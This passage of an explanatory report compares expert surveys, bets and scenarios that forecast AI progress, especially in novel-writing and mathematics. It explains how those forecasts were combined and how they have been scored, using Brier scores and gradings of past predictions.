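Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give 2059 for the same survey. The two teams started from the same answers but combined them differently. Each researcher had given three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by a later one and 90% by a later one still. Both teams fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, so that F₁(t) is the first person's probability that AI can do it within t years. Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves of all n people:

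F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

They took the date when F(t) reached 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead described each curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and drew a single curve from the median shape and median scale.

Suppose three researchers' forecasts follow exponential curves that reach 50% after 10, 40 and 100 years. The median method gives 40 years, the middle researcher's date. Averaging the curves gives about 31 years, because by then the three probabilities are 89%, 42% and 19%, which average 50%. The gap between 2049 and 2059 can arise in the same way, without either team making a mistake. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

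| Survey | What has to happen | How the answers were combined | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | It becomes feasible | Average of the curves | 2049 |
| 2016, reanalysed | It becomes feasible | Median shape and scale | 2059 |
| 2019 | Someone does it and makes it public | Median shape and scale | 2034 |
| 2023 | It becomes feasible | Average of the curves | 2033 or earlier |

Only dates from the same method are comparable, so the forecast moved about 25 years earlier between 2016 and 2019, not 15. The change is more striking because Zhang and colleagues had made the condition harder to meet by requiring AI to have achieved the milestone publicly, so that people could tell whether it had happened. They suggest that progress in language models may explain the earlier date. But different people answered in 2019, and each milestone received only about 37 forecasts on average.

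Later surveys again asked about feasibility. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected around 250 answers per task in 2023. The best-seller task is not on their list of tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, so its forecast date was 2033 or earlier. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. Most of the change in the best-seller forecast since 2016 had therefore probably happened by 2022.

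The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than years of progress do. In the same survey, the date for automating every occupation, rather than doing every task, was 2098. The answer format matters too. In 2023, half the researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability of the event by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)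 lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

### Cases that are hard to settle

Anyone can check whether a book is on a best-seller list, but the list ranks books by sales, which depend on publicity and the author's fame as well as quality. A short story seldom sells as a book on its own, so an excellent one might never have a chance to reach the list. Someone would then have to decide whether it was "good enough" to do so.

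Three further cases show how much depends on the choice between the two wordings.

| What happens | "Feasible" | "Achieved and made public" |
|---|---|---|
| An editor heavily rewrites a model's draft, which becomes a best-seller | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model writes a best-seller, but the named author keeps this secret | True | False until someone reveals it |
| A lab could produce a best-seller but never tries | True | False |

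Neither wording limits human editing, although the researchers restricted human help in other questions. One from 2016 was about AI proving mathematical theorems "routinely and autonomously", and several new ones in 2023 ruled out further human input after a one-sentence description of the task. Because the best-seller question has no such restriction, the author's friend could argue that any amount of editing is allowed. The author could reply that if a person rewrites every page, that person and not the AI has written the book.

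Banning all editing would be unfair, since publishers edit human novelists too. A better rule would allow the changes an editor would normally make to a person's manuscript and require a record of them. This rule still wouldn't settle a case like Coral Hart's, because she plans each romance before a model writes it.

Undisclosed use is a bigger problem for the 2019 wording. Authors have reason to hide AI use, because publishers have cancelled books on suspicion alone. An AI-written novel could already have been a best-seller without the forecast counting as true. An AI-text detector would not settle whether AI wrote a book. Nobody appears to have publicly acknowledged a New York Times best-seller written mostly by AI.

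If nobody tries to produce a best-seller, judges using the feasibility wording have no event to check and must estimate what would have happened. They could ask readers to compare machine-written novels with recent best-sellers blind, but readers' preferences don't translate directly into sales. Feasibility is still the fairer question to ask AI researchers, because they know more about what a lab could do than about what publishers will choose to sell.

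### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

Some forecasters leave the hard cases to judges. On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sceptic of generative AI, made a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks.

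At these odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his probability p of winning satisfies

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000, and therefore p > 10/11, or about 91%

The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident. They show much less about Marcus, who would find the bet favourable even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance of winning. Both men say that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the winner gains only the right to choose where all $22,000 goes.

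Under the terms of the bet, a task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage suggest might mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It can count even if nobody has tried it, for example because it would not be profitable. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and it can consult anyone and take months.

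The budget would let a team generate many novels and submit the best one. The harness NSTAgent wrote a 100,000-word novel for $1.32, so a million dollars would pay for about 750,000 of them. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, enough for one person to read sixty novels and choose one. But the task of writing books also requires "little or no human involvement", and judges would have to decide whether choosing one novel in sixty breaks that rule.

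Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, which have to be good enough for an Oscar, AI must pass all eight others, including Nobel-caliber discoveries. The quality of AI fiction could therefore decide the bet, even if AI does very well on the other tasks.

### What the judges would need

One task is to read new mainstream novels without seeing their reviews and reliably answer questions about plot, characters and motives, including things a reader would infer. This is the easiest of the writing and research tasks to test. The judges could use novels published after the model's knowledge cut-off, block its web access and give the same questions to people who had read the books. They would still have to define "reliably". Human readers of NoCha's new novels judged 97% of single claims correctly, which could serve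 as a standard. The best score on the newer test SagaScale, about 80%, would probably be too low, but none of the leading models of December 2026 has a published result on it.

Another task is to write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations (false statements with no basis in reliable sources). Judges would need a sample that included little-known people, a fact-checker, readers to compare the results with published obituaries, and a limit on errors. If an obituary contains 40 checkable statements and a model has an independent 99.5% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a perfect obituary is 0.995^40, or about 82%. That model would almost certainly fail if judges required 20 perfect obituaries, but it might pass if they ignored small slips.

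AI can meet the standard of "Pulitzer-caliber books" without winning a Pulitzer Prize. This makes it possible to judge the task by 2027, but it also removes the clearest evidence of success. The most convincing substitute would be a blind comparison in which experienced prize jurors read complete machine-written books alongside recent Pulitzer finalists. Existing blind comparisons fall well short of this because they used only short texts. The standard is also unstable, since in 2012 the Pulitzer board awarded no fiction prize although its jury had nominated three novels. The task covers non-fiction too, where jurors would have to check sources and might expect original reporting.

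Judges would also need a complete record of what people did, because they cannot tell from a finished book who planned it or how many drafts someone threw away.

The forecast of "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" is the hardest to settle by a deadline. Scientists can take decades to see whether a discovery has changed their field, and a biological hypothesis also needs experiments. A mathematical proof doesn't need experiments, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so judges would have to decide whether it counts as science.

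Even if judges accept mathematics, the most famous proofs of 2026 do not clearly meet the terms. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost several times the suggested budget, though the same work might cost much less by the end of 2027. The work on the Riemann hypothesis required an expert to steer Claude for about six weeks, which is within ten person-weeks but hard to call little human involvement. OpenAI's October manuscripts fit the terms on budget and human involvement better, but judges would still have to decide whether any of those results shifted a paradigm.

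The bet also includes a task that shows how to make such tests precise, which is to translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original version, Marcus and Brundage specified a test on 20 papers from different areas and required success on all 20. A similar rule for books might specify the number of books and jurors, and the share of jurors who must rate the AI's books as highly as the finalists. Both sides would then know in advance what evidence would count, although the rule would not define literary merit.

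### A scenario with Pulitzer-worthy novels

Other forecasters combine several abilities into a single scenario. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of more than 300 experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters, people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave the panel three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, does years of research in days or weeks, programs better than any person and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the "slow progress" scenario, it writes decent short stories, but people have to rewrite its novels heavily.

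An ability counts in these scenarios if a system has it, even if nobody uses it. It also has to cost no more than a professional's pay for the same time and usually has to be as reliable as the professional.

The researchers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality, rather than how probable each scenario was. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, leaving about half for a "moderate" scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. After critics objected, they changed the wording by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

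The difference is easiest to see with two imaginary experts. Ana is certain that the panel will disagree and that 23% will choose rapid progress. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. They expect the same average share:

Ana: 23%

Ben: 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

Yet Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress, and Ana thinks there is no chance of it. If asked for the single most likely share, Ben would answer 0%. Readers therefore cannot turn the published figure into a probability unless they know what each expert had in mind.

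An advantage of the design is that the institute can count the panel's votes and reward the people who predicted them well, whereas nobody can look up whether a whole scenario has come true. One of the researchers also defended treating each figure as the probability that reality will best match that scenario, arguing that a large group's judgement is informative. That may be a reasonable approximation if panelists answered with their own probabilities in mind, but the question did not ask them to.

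Even a perfect probability would reveal little about novels, because panelists have to choose one scenario for everything. As of December 2026, the slow scenario describes AI fiction fairly well, but in it AI rarely solves hard research problems, which is no longer true in mathematics. A panelist could therefore choose rapid progress because of the mathematics while thinking AI novels were poor. If most of the panel chose that scenario in 2030, the author's friend could not use the vote to win a bet about fiction.

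The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), handled a related question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) better. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen if it did.

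This question still relies on a vote, but respondents give the probability of a definite event. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens at all and, assuming it does, a year of 2050. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. The survey also included a question about the timing of rapid progress, but the institute's published highlights focus on AGI and AI's overall impact. Experts had become slightly more confident since 2025 that AI's impact by 2040 would be very large.

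Novelist is presumably one of the occupations in the AGI definition, but a system could write better than nine in ten professional novelists and still not deserve a Pulitzer. The two forecasts therefore set different standards for fiction.

### From one success to a fulfilled forecast

Suppose that in 2027 a novel reaches the New York Times best-seller list, and its author then announces that a language model wrote it. Anyone who concludes that the best-seller forecast has come true must accept five claims, each open to objection: that the announcement is honest, that the model did the work that matters, that the novel met the stated standard, that one success is enough, and that the standard captures what the forecast was about.

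An announcement that AI wrote a best-seller might exaggerate the model's part, because the claim would attract attention. Saved prompts and drafts would help outsiders check it, and so would letting them run the same system to see whether it produced comparable novels. The same problem arises in mathematics, where proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct but not that a model found it from one prompt.

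Even an honest announcement can leave out how much a person contributed. In the case of the prizewinning Chinese story, a person discarded most of what the model wrote. The human contribution matters a lot if the forecast is that AI will write a good story by itself, but not if it is only that AI will produce publishable sentences.

If the author had announced the model's role before publication, the novel might also have reached the list because people bought it out of curiosity, as some may have done with Thélyson Orélien's novel. A book that reached the list before anyone knew about the model's role would be better evidence that readers wanted the book for itself.

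Whether one success is enough depends on the wording. The best-seller question requires only one book, but Marcus and Brundage use the plurals "books" and "discoveries", and the 2016 question about theorems required AI to prove them routinely. Many thousands of ebooks with AI text appear every month, so one best-seller among them would not give a publisher reason to expect another.

The last objection is that a forecast can come true as worded without showing what it was meant to show. Researchers in 2016 probably took a best-seller as a sign that AI could hold a large audience's attention with a good story. A formulaic novel with a famous name on the cover could reach the best-seller list without showing this. The author's friend could fairly reply that the author had accepted the criteria and was now changing them because she had lost.

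It makes sense to settle a bet by the agreed criteria, since they are useless if the loser can revise them afterwards, but someone judging what AI can do would be right to look past the list and read the novel. Marcus and Brundage try to serve both purposes by giving their judges broad discretion. That makes it harder to win on a technicality, but neither man can be sure before 2028 which books the judges would accept.

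## How the forecasts have scored so far

Several people have graded old forecasts about AI. Most of the grades concern mathematics, programming and company revenue, and very few concern memory, books or research ideas.

### Scoring a probability

A common way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

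score = (p − outcome)²

Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two people forecast in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and one said 7% while the other said 60%. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, so their scores are

7% forecast: (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86

60% forecast: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

Graders average the scores over many forecasts. Exaggerating does not help a forecaster's score. If the forecast probability is p and the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

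The 7% is a real forecast, which Benjamin Todd (2026) calls "woefully off" in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Other people forecast 60%, but with different deadlines. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast also scores 0.16, although the proof came fourteen years before the deadline. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would do it in 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year as jessicata, marked this false, so it scores 0.36.

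One event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. About 7% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance will happen, and the Millennium problem might be one of them. Even twenty such forecasts would reveal little, because if each forecast is right and the events are independent, there is a 23% chance that none of them will happen. AI forecasts also tend to fail together, because a forecaster who underestimates the general pace of progress may get ten questions wrong from that one mistake.

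Grading only the forecasts that are already settled creates a bias. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI advances a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and exactly 50 of them will. By 2026, 20 have happened and the other 80 are still unsettled. A grader who counts only the settled forecasts will find that all 20 advances happened and wrongly conclude that the forecaster underestimated AI. Waiting until 2030 would solve this, and so would asking the forecaster in advance for the probability of each advance by 2026.

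### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

Patrick Levermore (2023) largely avoided this bias by grading every task on a list on the same date. He used 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and counted a task as done only if someone had publicly done it.

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, while the researchers' answers had implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27; he gives both figures) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29). The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace.

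The researchers were less successful at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. Giving every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. Levermore judges the researchers more favourably, because randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks worsened the score to 0.31. His method also put them at a disadvantage by rounding most probabilities down.

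The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and disagreed with Levermore about only one task, writing a high-school history essay, which he counted as done. He compared the date AI first did each task with the date by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of doing so. Six forecasts were too early and six too late, an even split that good forecasts should produce.

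Alexander then graded a 2022 survey that repeated the questions, and the forecasts did much worse. AI achieved nine tasks before the dates by which researchers had given it a 50% chance, and none after. For eight of the nine, researchers had put the chance of this happening so early below 10%. AI could already do some of the tasks when the researchers answered. They didn't expect it to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but it had reached that level in 2019.

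Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard task, whatever the current date. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three. If he is right, the success of the 2016 survey was partly luck. However, some of the hardest tasks moved the other way. The date for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for a best-selling novel moved from 2046 to 2032. (These are median answers, so the 2016 dates differ from those that other researchers calculated from fitted curves.)

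### Who underestimated recent progress

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says that advances the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054, 28 years after AI did so. According to Portfolio, only about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was much closer when he predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, a forecast Gary Marcus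 called "pure fantasy".

Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three had outcomes within the range he gave and two had outcomes far above it. But he did this grading in October. Since the best score on a benchmark can't fall, the results by then could show that a forecast for December was too low, but he would have to wait until the end of the year to find out whether it was too high.

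The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* supports Todd's view of superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled so far, which also cover energy and weapons, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

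Some forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Of their forecasts for the other four benchmarks, two were too low, one was too high and one was nearly exact.

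The forecasters had some help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24%, already above the median that these enthusiasts had forecast for the end of 2025 before the announcement.

Taylor collected bold predictions that people had volunteered about 2025 and found that these, by contrast, mostly overestimated AI. She points out that this sample is skewed, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. Dario Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Taylor graded this false, though commenters disagreed about what "90 percent of the code" meant.

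The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades its own one-year predictions. Of 69 made since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions don't include probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She graded the tasks in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

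| Area | 80% forecast | Grade | 20% forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
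| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a text game as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra had assumed that AI agents were clearly capable of writing the mathematics paper, because they had solved more than a dozen open problems. But several people told her that agents could not explain their research well enough to write it alone. She decided that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", but that agents' writing was still so poor that they might not meet its literal wording by December. If the forecast counts as met, her 20% scores 0.64. Otherwise, it scores 0.04. OpenAI's October manuscripts strengthen the case for counting the forecast as met, since nearly all of them came from a single prompt.

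Cotra concludes that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected. But if her forecasts were perfectly calibrated, we would expect AI to do four of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance, and one of the five she gave a 20% chance, by the end of the year. The results will match that exactly if AI does one more of the 80% tasks and the paper counts. Ten forecasts are too few to show much either way, but they don't show that she badly underestimated AI.

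### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then surpasses people at everything during 2027. It gives no probabilities to score, so two of its authors estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. For example, if AI systems took nine months to reach a benchmark score that took six months in the scenario, the pace would be 67%.

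Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The 65% figure is an average over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered less important than what AI could do.

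*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from the forecasters' decision to drop some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They also admitted that AI was less prominent than they had expected in a poll about the country's most important problems, and that China had not merged its AI projects, as they had predicted it would.

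The forecasters' expected dates got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating programming at a leading AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These gradings are useful evidence about programming and the speed of the industry, but they provide almost no evidence about novels or an author's archive.

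### Results for each ability

Mathematics has the clearest record, and most forecasters predicted dates that were years too late. The main exception, because of its wording, is Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which has a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Navier–Stokes proof might not meet those terms for years, if at all.

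The graded forecast closest to keeping up with research comes from the 2016 survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2026 AI would be better than an expert at answering open-ended factual questions that anyone could research on Google. Levermore and Alexander both counted this as done by early 2023. Finding every relevant study and noticing retractions are harder, and nobody seems to have graded a forecast about either.

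Almost nobody has graded forecasts about memory. In 2025, a LessWrong user called Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that, by February 2026, there would be a small model as capable as GPT-4 that kept learning by updating its weights and so had practically no context limit. Taylor published her grades before that deadline, and no later grade seems to exist. The forecast would score 0.06 if it came true and 0.56 if it didn't. There seems to be no graded forecast about remembering one author's books.

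The record for books is also thin. Researchers in 2016 gave a 10% chance that an AI best-seller would be feasible by 2026. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both marked it as not achieved. If it is still not feasible, the 10% forecast scores an excellent 0.01, but if a leading lab could produce one and has not tried, it scores 0.81. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor graded this prediction correct and thought AI could perhaps pass only one of the tasks, understanding new novels.

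Cotra's forecasts about game design are the closest to a test of long fiction. She says AI can probably make a visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale, but not one as good as those she admires. AI did better than forecast in one test of short imitations, where experts picked out Daniel Dennett's real answers far less often than the researchers who built the model of him had expected.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a rare forecast made before an experiment. Twelve of its authors estimated the probability that an AI agent would write a paper on an open question and get a favourable review from researchers already working on that question. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. The average was about 37%, using the middle of each range and 10% for the lowest. Seven expected that if the agent failed, it would be for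 lack of creativity and judgement.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on each of two problems, alongside human teams with the same starting point. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made substantive progress, and experts rejected both. If this is the same experiment, the twelve forecasts would average a Brier score of about 0.19, which is better than answering 50% every time, but only because most forecasters were sceptical. Two papers are very little evidence, and newer models might do better, though a repeat of one problem with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

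### Whether the graded forecasts are the easy ones

The record in mathematics may not be a good reason to expect the other abilities early, mainly because people can only grade forecasts with clear outcomes, and tasks with clear outcomes are also easier to train AI to do. Cotra says that she chose the tasks on her own list partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Her results fit this, with mathematics well ahead of her expectations and organising events and making videos roughly on track.

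Revenue is the best evidence against the objection, because nobody can train a model directly on a company's sales. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found AI more useful than even these enthusiasts had expected, but revenue does not show which abilities they were paying for. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

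Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He was wrong about mathematics, where AI systems solved open problems soon after they succeeded at problems with known answers. This is evidence that the same could happen in fiction or criminology, though neither field has a proof checker.

Todd, Cotra, *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report all graded their own forecasts, which also affects how much weight these results deserve. Levermore and Alexander graded other people's. Admitting an error usually makes a grader more credible, but Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so his finding that his detailed forecasts were too cautious supports his larger argument. The 65% estimate for *AI 2027* is more convincing in this respect because it counted against the graders themselves.

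The evidence that people underestimated AI is therefore strong for mathematics and revenue, and fairly strong for programming. It is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will take decades to write a good novel, but it is not enough to estimate an earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so we cannot use forecasters' records on benchmarks to decide whom to trust about more distant events.
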